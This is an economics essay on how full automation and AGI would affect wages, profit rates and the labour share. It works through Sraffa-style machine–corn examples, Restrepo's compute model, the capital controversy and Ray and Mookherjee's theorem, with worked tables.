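The frontiers cross at a profit rate of 129%. Firms adopt the new method only if the profit rate is below that. Wirkierman notes that the economist Wassily Leontief drew such frontiers for the United States in 1985. Leontief compared the methods of the late 1970s with those he expected computers to bring by 2000, and found that the incentive to switch depended on the wage and profit rate. If the remaining jobs demand much more skill, the maximum wage rises by less, because an hour of skilled work counts as more than an hour of ordinary labour.

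Starting from a profit rate of 50%, firms in the example would switch. If the wage stays at 1.82 bushels, the profit rate rises to 107%. If the profit rate stays at 50%, the wage rises to 2.91 bushels. The price equations are equally consistent with any division of the gains between these two extremes, so a strong union could make a large difference to wages even though machine shops now need only a fifth as many workers for each machine.

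### Machines made without workers

If machine shops use the method with no workers, in which half a machine makes one machine, the price of a machine cancels out, as in Dmitriev's example. Then 1 + r = 1 ÷ 0.5, so the profit rate is 100%.

The same thing happens when there are several basic goods. In Steedman's automated economy, it takes 1 unit of software and 1 of hardware to produce 5 units of software, and 3 of software and 5 of hardware to produce 8 units of hardware. Suppose the two industries produce 100 units of software and 149 of hardware. Together they use up 76 units of software and 113 of hardware, which is 75.9% of the output of each. No other proportions give the same percentage for both goods. The number 0.759 is the largest eigenvalue of the input matrix, the table of inputs per unit of output, and economists usually write it λ. Then

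1 + r = 1 ÷ λ

Since 1 ÷ 0.759 is 1.317, the profit rate is 31.7%, the same figure Steedman calculated from his price equations. The basket of 100 units of software and 149 of hardware has the proportions of Sraffa's standard commodity. Its surplus is 31.7% of its inputs whatever the two prices are, so finding the profit rate doesn't require valuing the capital first.

In an economy with workers, 1 ÷ λ − 1 is only the maximum profit rate, and owners earn it only if the wage is zero. Carrasco Jiménez's proof of this relies on an explicit assumption that labour is indispensable. We can see why from the original machine equation, rearranged so that wages stand alone:

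p − (1 + r) × 0.25p = 0.5w

If profits take everything beyond replacement, the left side is zero, so w must be zero as well. Without workers, the right side is zero at any wage, so the left side must also be zero and the profit rate is always at its maximum.

### The highest wage a worker can earn

People can still find work in this economy if their wages are less than the cost of using the machines they save. Using a machine for one period costs a firm (1 + r)p, the price of the machine plus profit on it. Growing a bushel without people takes 0.3 machines, and a bushel sells for 1, so using a whole machine costs 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33 bushels.

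In a machine shop, employing half a worker reduces the number of machines needed from 0.5 to 0.25. One worker therefore saves half a machine, worth 1.67 bushels. On a farm, employing a quarter of a worker reduces the number needed from 0.3 to 0.25, so one worker saves a fifth of a machine, worth 0.67 bushels. The highest wage anyone can earn is therefore 1.67 bushels, and people who insisted on their old wage of 1.82 would find no work.

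Suppose engineers then improve the method that uses no people, so that making a machine takes 0.4 machines and later 0.3, while the other methods stay the same.

| Machines needed to make a machine | Profit rate | Price of a machine (bushels) | Most machines a worker can save | Highest wage (bushels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.67 | 0.5, in a machine shop | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 150% | 1.33 | 0.3, in a machine shop | 1.00 |
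| 0.3 | 233% | 1.00 | 0.2, on a farm | 0.67 |

Using a machine for a period costs 3.33 bushels in every row, because the machine's price falls as the profit rate rises. The wage falls because a worker in a machine shop saves fewer machines. By the last row, that worker saves only a tenth of a machine, worth 0.33 bushels, and can earn more on a farm. With the partly automated method, workers could have bargained for some or all of the gain. Here each improvement raises the profit rate and lowers the highest wage anyone will pay.

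Better farming, by contrast, would leave the profit rate at 100%, since corn is not basic. If growing a bushel without people took 0.25 machines instead of 0.3, and making a machine still took 0.5, corn would be cheaper relative to machines. Using a machine for a period would then cost 4 bushels, and a worker in a machine shop could earn 2.00 bushels instead of 1.67. Farm workers, however, would save no machines, so they could earn nothing on the farms.

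### What is left for bargaining

These are the highest wages that firms will pay, and people may have to accept less. When the wage was 1 bushel, the machine shops still hired people and the profit rate was 150%, not 100%. Because machines can make machines, the profit rate has a floor and the wage has a ceiling, but workers and owners can still bargain below that ceiling. Before automation, workers could in principle have pushed the wage up to 2.40 bushels and profits down to zero. Now, if they demand more than 1.67, the machine shops replace them and owners still earn 100%.

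Even below the ceiling, bargaining may have little effect. If firms want more machines than the available workers can help to make, they will make some with workers and some without. Both methods must then produce machines at the same cost, which adds the missing equation and fixes the wage at 1.67 bushels. This wage equals the cost saved by using labour, much as rent in Ricardo's theory equals the cost saved by using better land.

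Workers outside the basic industries can still gain at owners' expense. In the last row of the table, making a machine takes 0.3 machines. If people worked on the farms for a wage of 0.5 bushels and that wage rose to 0.6, the profit rate would stay at 233%, but the price of a machine would drop from 1.05 to 1.02 bushels. Owners would still make as many machines from each machine they invest, but each would buy less corn, so the profit rate does not fully measure how income is divided.

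The interest rate can't set the profit rate either. Suppose a central bank holds interest at 5% in the economy where one machine makes two. Someone who borrows to buy a machine has two to sell at the end of the period. Buying the machine gives the same return as lending only if the money price of a machine falls by about 48% each period. The interest rate can affect how fast money prices fall, but the profit rate measured in machines stays at 100%.

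### D'Orlando's robots

D'Orlando nevertheless argues that robots would make the classical approach more useful. Classical economists took the wage as given at subsistence, treated profits as what remained, and expected social classes to fight over the surplus. He thinks mass unemployment would bring back much of this situation. The unemployed would live on a subsistence income that depended on government policy rather than anyone's productivity, and a few robot owners would be in political conflict with everyone else. He sees marginal productivity theory as a theory of how to use scarce resources, which is of little use when the main question is who owns the output.

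To build his model, D'Orlando takes Sraffa's price equations and puts robots in the place of workers. Capitalists own humanoid robots and rent them to entrepreneurs, who organise production and earn the profits. In the machine–corn economy, with x for the rental of one robot in bushels and each robot doing one worker's job, the original methods give

Machines: p = (1 + r) × 0.25p + 0.5x

Corn: 1 = (1 + r) × 0.25p + 0.25x

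Only the name of the payment has changed, so the frontier is the same as before. The rental can be anything from zero to 2.40 bushels, and something outside the equations has to set it. D'Orlando points to the relative power of people and robot owners, which works through subsidies, taxes and other government measures.

But firms can build robots, and his equations do not include the production of robots as an industry with its own profit rate. Suppose a robot lasts one period and takes the same inputs as a machine, 0.25 machines and 0.5 robots. It then costs the same as a machine, p. If people who invest in robots earn the same profit rate as everyone else, the rental has to be (1 + r)p. Put that into the machine equation:

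p = (1 + r) × 0.25p + 0.5 × (1 + r)p = (1 + r) × 0.75p

The profit rate is 33.3%, the price of a machine or a robot is 1.5 bushels, and the rental is 2 bushels, so outside forces have nothing left to determine. If robot owners charged a rental of 2.20 bushels, the entrepreneurs' profit rate would fall to 16%, while a robot that cost 1.55 bushels to build would return 42%. Investors would then build more robots until the rental fell back to 2 bushels. The wage is not fixed in this way, because people do not raise children as an investment to earn the going rate of profit.

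D'Orlando considered treating robots as ordinary inputs but rejected this in a note, arguing that it misses what is specific to robots and is of little use for studying technological unemployment. He may be right about unemployment, since his version shows directly which jobs robots take. His version works less well for distribution. The robots' rental remains undetermined only if competitors cannot build more of them, for instance because of a patent or a chip shortage, and in that case the owners are collecting a rent.

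So D'Orlando is right that Sraffa's theory works without workers or labour values. Prices still have to let each industry replace its inputs, and owners still make a profit when every labour value is zero. The claim that wage bargaining settles distribution is much weaker, because when machines make machines, the profit rate depends on how many machines it takes to make one. Political power would still matter, but mainly through taxes and transfers after owners had received their income. D'Orlando himself notes that people won such concessions in the past partly because employers needed their work, and that they may be unable to defend them once employers no longer do.

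### Profit and growth in von Neumann's model

In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of a growing economy that treated labour somewhat like a robot. Renaud and Cockshott explain that labour in his model is a produced input, made from the food, clothing and other goods that workers need to survive. All outputs grow at the same rate, which equals the profit rate. Kurz and Salvadori (2003), in *Classical Economics and Modern Theory*, argue that von Neumann and Sraffa share a classical framework despite the differences in their mathematics. Von Neumann's model most resembles Sraffa's early equations, in which workers receive a fixed ration and the profit rate is also determined within the system. Sraffa's later system leaves one variable open because workers may receive more than their upkeep, whereas robots receive only upkeep, such as electricity and spare parts.

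Renaud and Cockshott observe that von Neumann's mathematics would apply equally well if robots supplied all the labour. Firms would buy and sell, earn profits and put all their output into more machines and robots, with no human consumers, until they reached the physical limits of the Earth. With only a small change, the model can also describe the opposite case, in which owners spend the whole surplus on luxuries and the economy does not grow.

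The automated machine–corn economy can do either. It had 72 machines, and making a machine took half a machine.

| Profits reinvested | Machines used to make machines | Machines used to grow corn | Corn for the owners (bushels) | Growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 36 | 120 | 0% |
| Half | 54 | 18 | 60 | 50% |
| All | 72 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The profit rate is 100% in every row. The growth rate equals the profit rate times the share of profits that owners reinvest. If owners consume everything, the economy resembles one that Ricardo imagined, in which machinery did all the work and "nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist".

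Kurz and Salvadori's book includes an imagined conversation between Adam Smith and Ricardo about growth models from the 1980s and 1990s. In the simplest of these models, every input is capital, so technology determines the profit rate and saving then determines the growth rate, as in the table. The Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor had argued that in economies with workers, investment determines the share of income going to profits. If capitalists invest more and save a fixed share of their profits, the profit share has to rise until it supplies enough saving, and the wage share falls. That cannot happen when there are no wages to reduce. If the owners of the 72 machines invest more, they get faster growth and less corn, and the profit rate stays at 100%.

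## What does marginal productivity theory predict for wages?

In marginal productivity theory, the wage equals the extra output that one more worker adds. Economists usually expect investment to raise wages because machines can increase what each worker adds. Under full automation, whether investment raises wages depends on whether people work with the machines or compete against them. If machines can do every job, the theory predicts, much as Sraffa's equations do, that nobody can earn more than it would cost to have machines do the same work.

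### Why firms pay marginal products

Take a farm that grows Y bushels of corn with K machines and L workers:

Y = 2 × √(K × L)

In an economy whose farms grow 200 bushels with 100 machines and 100 workers, one more worker would add about 1 bushel, and so would one more machine. Farms would want more workers at any lower wage and fewer at any higher one, so competition sets the wage at labour's marginal product, about 1 bushel. Competition for machines sets their rental, the price of using one for a period, in the same way.

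Wages and rentals then come to 100 bushels each, which together equal the whole harvest. This happens because the farm has constant returns to scale, meaning that 1% more of every input gives 1% more output. Here 1% more output is 2 bushels, of which the extra worker contributes 1 and the extra machine contributes 1. The marginal products of all 100 workers and 100 machines therefore add up to 200 bushels. The general result is called Euler's theorem. With increasing returns, the marginal products would add up to more than the harvest, so no farm could pay every input its marginal product.

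*Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019) models firms that need some staff before they can produce anything. Firms cover the cost of these staff by charging a markup, and each input receives its marginal product divided by the markup. If the markup is 1.25, a worker who adds 1 bushel earns 0.8 bushels. Market power therefore lowers wages, but they still rise and fall with the marginal product.

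### When more machines raise wages

Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. If the farm has 400 machines instead of 100, it grows 400 bushels. An extra worker now adds 2 bushels because each worker has four machines to use, so the wage doubles even though nobody works harder. An extra machine adds only 0.5 bushels.

How much wages rise depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace one input with the other. The farm's formula is one case of a more general one:

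Y = 200 × [0.5 × (K ÷ 100)^ρ + 0.5 × (L ÷ 100)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes the one used for the farm. Every case below has 100 workers.

| Elasticity of substitution | Wage, 100 machines | Wage, 400 machines | Wage, 10,000 machines | Labour share, 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 99% |
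| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9% |
| Infinite | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1% |

In the last row, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and the formula reduces to Y = K + L. Each worker adds 1 bushel however many machines there are, so investment doesn't change the wage. In every other row, more machines raise the wage, even where the labour share falls sharply. *The Future of Work and Capital* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) uses a formula of this type and wrongly concludes that wages go to zero as AGI capital accumulates. When the elasticity is above 1 but finite, the paper's own approximation for labour's marginal product rises with AGI capital, as the wage does in the third row, while the labour share goes to zero.

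Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, argue that such formulas have a serious limitation because they imply that technical progress always raises everyone's wages. They therefore separate robots, which compete with workers, from ordinary capital such as buildings, which both robots and workers need. In their model, better robots lower wages at first. Wages recover as owners add more buildings and ordinary machines, but in the basic version this can easily take generations. Income per head rises by 30% to 240% in the long run, depending on the version.

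Hoon considers robots that replace workers one for one, and assumes that owners can convert ordinary machines into robots immediately. Suppose our farm has 400 machines and 100 workers, so that a worker earns 2 bushels and a machine 0.5. A robot doing a worker's job could also earn 2 bushels, so owners convert machines until a machine and a robot earn the same. The farm then has 250 machines and 150 robots. The harvest rises from 400 to 500 bushels, but the wage falls to 1. The wage then stays at 1 even if owners add more capital. If they double their capital to 800, they hold 450 machines and 350 robots, and there is still one machine for each worker or robot.

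Hoon finds the opposite for robots that only make people more productive, for example by helping older workers lift heavy loads. Wages may fall when such robots arrive, but they then rise steadily as owners invest. This result assumes that there are still jobs robots can help with but not do.

Before machines can do everything, AI can also move income from some workers to others. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) assumes that people make all the AI, and that AI complements some people's skills and replaces others'. If spending on AI equals 20% of output and half of that pays for complementary workers, the replaceable workers' share of income is 10 percentage points lower than without AI, and the complementary workers' share is 10 points higher. The total wage share is unchanged, but only because making AI takes labour.

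AI's effect on wages also depends on which of its abilities improve. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, study problems that require two kinds of knowledge, where AI is better than people at one and worse at the other. In one of their cases, machines do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to people. If AI improves where it is already stronger, machines stop passing on problems that people could not have solved anyway, so people's time becomes more valuable. If AI improves where it is weaker, and people and machines can combine partial solutions, machines stop passing on problems that people could have solved, and labour income falls. If each side can only hand over complete solutions, labour income can rise or fall.

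### Restrepo's model

Restrepo supposes that computing power, or compute, can do every kind of work. The amount of any kind of work, X, is

X = L + Q ÷ α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replicate one person. Output depends on all the kinds of work together, with constant returns to scale. Total compute is limited at any moment but grows without end, and competition ensures that people and compute go where they add most to output.

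An example is an economy with two kinds of work, bookkeeping and nursing, where output is 2 × √(bookkeeping × nursing). A hundred people can each do either job. Doing one bookkeeper's work takes 1 unit of compute, and doing one nurse's work takes 4.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | 2 | 9% |
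| 40,000 | 20,200 | 2 | 1% |

With no compute, 50 people do each job. The first units of compute do bookkeeping, and people move to nursing until, at 100 units, everyone is a nurse. More compute then raises the nurses' wage, because more bookkeeping makes each nurse more productive. At 400 units, the wage reaches 2. An extra unit of compute now adds 0.5 to output, so the 4 units needed to do one nurse's work would also add 2. If the wage rose any further, hospitals would use compute instead. With more compute than this, compute does some of the nursing too, and the wage stays at 2.

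People and compute have gone from being complements to being perfect substitutes. Hiring a nurse frees 4 units of compute for other work, so a hundred nurses are worth exactly 400 units, and output is 0.5 × (compute + 400). Restrepo proves that the same thing happens with any number of jobs and any production function with constant returns, as long as all the work is what he calls bottleneck work:

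Output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of all workers)

Wage = A × compute equivalent of the worker

A is the output from one more unit of compute, and a worker's compute equivalent is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work they can do.

Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and food, logistics and science. People cannot remain the only ones doing such work. Their number is fixed, so as everything else expanded, an extra unit of the work would become more and more valuable until it was worth using compute to do it.

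Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without it and its price need not rise beyond some limit. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and possibly academic economics as examples. Firms may leave this work to people permanently, but its wages cannot keep rising, because people keep the work only while they cost less than the compute that could replace them.

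Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that compute could replace athletes, since spectators care about human struggle and achievement. If such work were a bottleneck, some wages would keep growing with the economy. In a slide version of his paper, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo replies that sport and art compete with entertainment made by AI. He adds that even an art form that everyone valued without limit would support growing wages for only a few people. He seems right about most workers, though he concedes that a few could become extremely rich from work that is valued because a human does it.

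*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a similar wage rule but a bleaker forecast. It predicts that pay for work that machines can measure falls towards the cost of compute, which goes to zero as compute grows. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, compute never becomes free in terms of goods, because more of it always produces more goods. In the table, an extra unit of compute still adds 0.5 to output when there are 40,000 units.

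The rule also matches the one for the automated machine–corn economy. There, a worker in a machine shop saved half a machine, and using a machine for a period cost 3.33 bushels, so the highest wage was 1.67 bushels. The 3.33 bushels are the marginal product of a machine, the corn that one more machine would grow, and correspond to Restrepo's A. The half machine corresponds to the worker's compute equivalent. Marginal productivity theory and Sraffa's equations therefore agree on the wage when machine shops use both methods, even though Sraffa's equations contain no marginal products.

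### Why average wages could be higher than before

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much at every point after AGI arrives as they did before. He imagines moving a representative 1% of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce as people did before. With constant returns, they would earn their old wages there. If the rest of the economy had been paying them less than that, the move would raise total output. But competition already makes output as large as possible, so their new wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

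The result applies to the average wage, so some workers can still earn less. Suppose that in the economy with two jobs, 50 people can only keep books and 50 can only nurse. Before AGI, they all earn 1. Once compute does both jobs, nurses earn 2 and bookkeepers earn 0.5. The average wage rises to 1.25, but bookkeepers' pay falls by half.

Better algorithms can also lower wages. If replicating a nurse takes 2 units of compute instead of 4, and the compute needed for bookkeeping does not change, the wage in the table falls from 2 to 1.41, even though each unit of compute produces more. If algorithms improve equally in both jobs, the wage stays at 2, because replicating a nurse takes half as much compute but each unit of compute is worth twice as much. The average wage cannot fall below 1, because workers would earn that on average in the zone without AGI.

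Thompson and colleagues object that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation, and that workers might lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the example, suppose there are 4,000 units of compute but nobody yet knows how to automate nursing. All 100 people are nurses, and their wage is 6.3, because bookkeeping is plentiful and nurses are scarce. When engineers learn to automate nursing, output rises from 1,265 to 2,200 and the wage drops to 2. That is still twice the wage in an economy without compute, as Restrepo's proof requires, but less than a third of the previous wage.

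Restrepo describes the same drop. If compute limits automation, wages move smoothly, as they do in the table. If algorithms are the limit, workers earn a premium for jobs that machines cannot yet do, and they lose it suddenly once machines can do the last of the tasks in those jobs.

The proof also assumes that people need nothing scarce except their own skill. The machine–corn economy does not meet this assumption, because its workers use machines that belong to someone else. When automation arrived, the price of using a machine for a period rose from 2.18 to 3.33 bushels. People in a zone without AGI would have to pay the higher price, so they could not earn their old wages. This is why the wage could fall from 1.82 to at most 1.67 bushels, which his theorem would seem to rule out.

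Land creates the same problem, since the zone would compete with data centres for sites. Restrepo acknowledges this, but answers that AGI may help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it does not, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs will still rise. That rise would benefit only people who own some of those inputs. Thompson and colleagues add rare earth minerals as a possible limit, and question whether owners with overwhelming political power would keep paying workers their marginal products.

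### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Without Restrepo's assumptions, a weaker guarantee remains. Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, and some people conclude that there will always be work for humans. Suppose a machine can keep 100 sets of books in an hour or look after 25 patients, while a person can manage only one of either. The machine gives up 4 sets of books for each patient it looks after, while the person gives up only one. Hiring the person as a nurse therefore saves money at any hourly wage below a twenty-fifth of the machine's hourly rental.

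That wage is positive, but it can be very small. If the machine rents for $5 an hour, a nurse can earn at most 20 cents. Looking after a patient would also cost 20 cents, so nurses could always afford nursing. They might not be able to afford food unless its price had fallen as much, and producing food takes land and energy as well as work. If only compute were scarce, as Restrepo assumes, average wages would buy at least what they did before AGI. If something else is also scarce, comparative advantage does not stop wages from falling below what people need to live.

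People may not even be able to specialise in jobs that machines leave to them. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle requires only one of two trading countries to specialise. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods, say bread and wine, and sets their relative price. Compute comes to resemble the larger country because it keeps growing while the number of people does not. If only people made wine, the supply of bread would keep growing while the supply of wine stayed fixed.

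The essay *wages under superintelligence* raises another difficulty, which is that most workers need equipment and compete for it with machines. If machines produced more per unit of capital than people in every task, the machines' owners could outbid anyone who wanted to equip a human worker. People could then earn only what they could produce without equipment, however fast capital accumulated. In the machine–corn economy, this would happen if methods that employed people used at least as many machines as methods that didn't. Employing workers would save no machines, and someone who could grow 0.2 bushels by hand would earn at most 0.2 bushels.

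### Can anyone measure the quantity of capital?

So far, we have treated capital as identical machines or units of compute. Real capital includes ships, barns and software, and the production function Y = F(K, L) combines them all into one number, K. In 1953, Joan Robinson complained that economics students learn to write this function and move on before they can ask what units K is measured in. Her article began a dispute that lasted about twenty years between economists linked to Cambridge in England, including Robinson and Sraffa, and others linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts, led by Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow.

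In *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, Cohen and Harcourt (2003) explain that in a model where capital is a single good, such as corn, more capital means a lower marginal product and so a lower rate of return. Scarcity then explains profits just as it explains wages. With many kinds of capital good, that explanation becomes circular, because their total value already depends on the rate of return.

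Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, gave an example in which this does real damage. There are two ways of making a bottle of champagne, using only labour, time and free grapes. In the first, 7 workers make brandy, which then ferments for a further period. In the second, 2 workers make grape juice, which ripens for a period, and then 6 workers shake the wine. Each wage bears compound interest until the champagne is ready, so the costs, in units of the wage, are

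First method: 7(1 + r)²

Second method: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

| Interest rate | Cost, first method | Cost, second method | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | First |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | Second |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | First |

At low interest rates the first method is cheaper because it needs fewer workers. At intermediate rates the second method is cheaper. At very high rates the first is cheaper again, because the interest on the 2 workers the second method hires three periods in advance grows so large. Economists call this return to an earlier method reswitching.

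Neither method is simply the more capital-intensive one. When the interest rate falls past 100%, firms switch from the first method to the second, and the value of capital per worker, counting wages paid in advance, falls by a sixth. Output per worker also falls, because a bottle now takes 8 workers instead of 7. According to the one-good theory, the lower interest rate should have led firms to use more capital and produce more per worker.

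Samuelson conceded that the simple theory "cannot be universally valid". But Mises Daily's *The Reswitching Question* quotes his suspicion that a modern economy has so many techniques that it probably does run into diminishing returns. Solow defended the one-good model as a useful approximation for measuring growth, but Cohen and Harcourt cite the economist Franklin Fisher, who found that a Cobb–Douglas function fits the data well whenever income shares are constant, even if no true aggregate function exists. A good fit in the past is therefore weak evidence about automation, which could change those shares a great deal.

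Christopher Bliss and Frank Hahn gave the more fundamental reply. General equilibrium theory, which determines all prices and quantities together, does not require adding up capital. Each type of machine has its own marginal product and rental, just as a nurse and a bookkeeper have different wages. This keeps marginal product pricing but gives up the claim that made it a theory of profits, that an input is cheaper where there is more of it. Bliss found no support for that claim in general equilibrium theory. *Reswitching as a Cause of Instability of Intertemporal Equilibrium* argues that reswitching can also make such an equilibrium unstable. Unemployment is usually expected to lower wages and so lead firms to adopt methods that use more labour, but with reswitching they may adopt methods that use less.

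### Does the objection matter without workers?

Reswitching requires a profit rate that can vary while the available methods stay the same. In Samuelson's example, the profit rate can vary because wages move in the opposite direction. If machines make machines and nothing else is scarce, each method allows only one profit rate. A method that uses half a machine to make one yields 100%, and a method that uses 0.4 yields 150%. At a profit rate of 150%, making a machine by the first method would cost 1.25 times its price. The method with the highest profit rate is always the cheapest, so no change in distribution can make firms switch back to the other.

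(The champagne makers might still switch twice if they used machines instead of workers. Improvements in machine-making could raise the profit rate from 25% to 75% and then to 150%, and they would choose the first method, then the second, then the first. But here new technology changes the profit rate, not a new division of income under the old technology.)

Under full automation, adding more capital does not keep lowering the rate of return. The profit rate in the automated machine–corn economy is 100% however many machines there are, and in Restrepo's model the value of a unit of compute eventually stops falling as compute grows. In both cases technology determines the return on capital, as the neoclassical economists said, but the scarcity of capital no longer affects it.

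Reswitching can return once land is scarce. Landowners then collect rent, and a higher rent means a lower profit rate, just as a higher wage did. If the 7, 2 and 6 in Samuelson's example are fields rented for a period instead of workers, the cost formulas stay the same, and the switches still occur at profit rates of 50% and 100%.

Compute may answer Robinson's question about units, because we can count operations without knowing the profit rate. Restrepo measures compute in floating-point operations per second and puts the economy's peak capacity at about 10^21. Thompson and colleagues note that what an operation achieves depends heavily on the algorithm, since better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. This is not a problem in itself, because Restrepo's α can fall over time and differ between tasks.

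Compute is hard to measure when different equipment suits different work. Suppose one chip can do 10 units of bookkeeping or 1 of nursing, and another can do 2 of either. If both kinds of work sell for the same price, the first chip is worth five times as much as the second. If nursing sells for 20 times as much as bookkeeping, the second is worth twice as much as the first. Neither chip contains more compute independently of prices. For physical work, Restrepo reinterprets compute as a bundle of computing and energy, and a nursing robot would also need motors and sensors. Unless these inputs are always combined in fixed proportions, we can add them up only at their prices, which may depend on the profit rate.

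So Robinson's objection still applies to statements about the total quantity of compute, including the formula in which output is proportional to it. It weakens the wage rule much less. A nurse cannot earn more than it costs to rent the cheapest equipment that could do the same work, and a hospital can work out that cost without knowing how much capital the economy has. But a single price of compute would no longer determine every wage. If scarce land left the profit rate free to vary, and nursing robots took longer to build than servers, a higher profit rate would raise the cost of replacing a nurse relative to the cost of replacing a bookkeeper.

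## Does capital's share approach one, and who ends up owning it?

In Restrepo's example with two jobs, the wage stopped at 2 while output went on growing, so the labour share fell towards zero. The share can also go to zero while wages rise without limit, if income from capital rises faster. Suppose robots can do a job alone but do it better with some human help. With R robots and H people, output is

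Y = R + 2 × √(R × H)

The first term is what the robots produce alone, and the second is what human help adds. If firms pay robots and people their marginal products, the results are:

| Robots per person | Output per person | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 100 | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 100 | 1% |

From the first row to the last, the wage rises a hundredfold and the income of robot owners about five thousandfold.

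Wages cannot rise like this in the automated machine–corn economy. Suppose all 50 workers work in the machine shops at the highest possible wage, 1.67 bushels, so wages total 83 bushels. Each machine earns its owner 1.67 bushels of profit. The labour share is then 33% with 100 machines, 5% with 1,000 and 0.5% with 10,000.

Ray and Mookherjee show that which of these two paths occurs depends on how many robots it takes to replace one more person once people are scarce relative to robots. If that number has an upper limit across all occupations, so does every wage. The limit was half a machine in the machine–corn economy and the worker's compute equivalent in Restrepo's model. In the table, one more person is worth half a robot in the first row and 99 in the last, and the number keeps growing. When it has no upper limit, every wage rises without limit too, provided that retraining costs have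 a ceiling and people keep buying some of every good.

### Ray and Mookherjee's theorem

When the theorem's five conditions all hold, income per head grows without limit and the labour share goes to zero, even if technology never improves.

The first is an asymmetry between physical and human capital. An investor can buy a thousand machines, but people can build up only their own skills, and further training for the same job eventually adds less and less. In some growth models, people can add to their skills without limit at a constant cost, so human capital keeps pace with machines and the labour share holds steady. Ray and Mookherjee also allow unlimited learning within a job, but the labour share still goes to zero as long as each further gain in skill costs more and more.

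Machines must also be able to do the work in every sector. Live music and hand-made pottery may be exceptions, because a human maker is part of what the buyer wants. If only people can supply such goods, the labour share cannot in the long run exceed the share of spending that goes to these goods. Their prices rise without limit as wages rise, and if buyers respond by spending an ever smaller share of their income on these goods, the labour share still goes to zero.

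Self-replication keeps the price of robots from rising with wages. If making robots takes people, higher wages make robots more expensive, which slows automation. The labour share then stays above some positive level, at least where firms cannot easily substitute machinery for work. How good robots must be to replicate themselves depends on how easily machinery can be substituted for work in robot-making. In the example from the first section, the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, so a robot had to do more than half of a person's work. At an elasticity of 0.25 it would have to do 79% of a person's work, and at 0.8 only 6%. At 1 or above, any useful robot would be good enough.

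Somebody must also be patient enough to reinvest. In the automated machine–corn economy, one machine becomes two, so an owner will accumulate machines if a bushel next period is worth more than half a bushel now. One group of such people is enough, whatever everyone else does. If nobody is that patient, the stock of machines stops growing and the labour share need not fall further.

The remaining condition is that, as people get richer, the shares of income they spend on different goods must settle down instead of shifting forever towards goods that machines cannot yet make cheaply. Ray and Mookherjee give a case where this fails. People spread their spending evenly over n goods, and n grows with income, but machines make only the first √n of them. Suppose wages are 60% of the cost of the rest. With 100 goods, machines make 10 and the labour share is 54%. With 10,000 goods, machines make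 100 and the share is 59.4%. Every good is eventually automated, yet the labour share approaches 60%, because spending shifts to newer goods faster than production is automated.

Feasibility and self-replication are facts about technology, and the asymmetry arises because nobody can buy or copy a worker. Saving and demand depend on what people want, so an engineer could establish that machines can do every job and build their own replacements and still not know whether the labour share would go to zero.

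Better technology neither removes the need for these conditions nor stops the labour share from falling. Ray and Mookherjee let firms direct research towards people, robots or other machines, with equal opportunities to improve each. Capital becomes so much more plentiful than labour that firms never gain more from improving labour, and the labour share still goes to zero. The labour share could last if research opportunities favoured people, as in an earlier model by Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo in which all new tasks initially go to humans.

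### Would people keep paying for people?

The demand condition is the easiest to doubt, since people might always want some things from other people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, shows how even a mild taste of this kind could keep the labour share high. Let K be the goods a person gets from machines and L the services they get from people:

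Satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machines can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so nobody needs human services to live well. But each person can supply only so much, while K can grow without limit. If L stays at 1 and prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, spending divides as follows:

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
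|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Human services become relatively more valuable because people have so much of everything else that another unit of it is worth almost nothing, not because their tastes change. Forethought adds that standard growth models miss this possibility because they treat output as a single good that people can consume or invest. If machines build machines but only people can give a concert, the number of robots can grow quickly while the price of a robot, measured in concerts, falls even faster.

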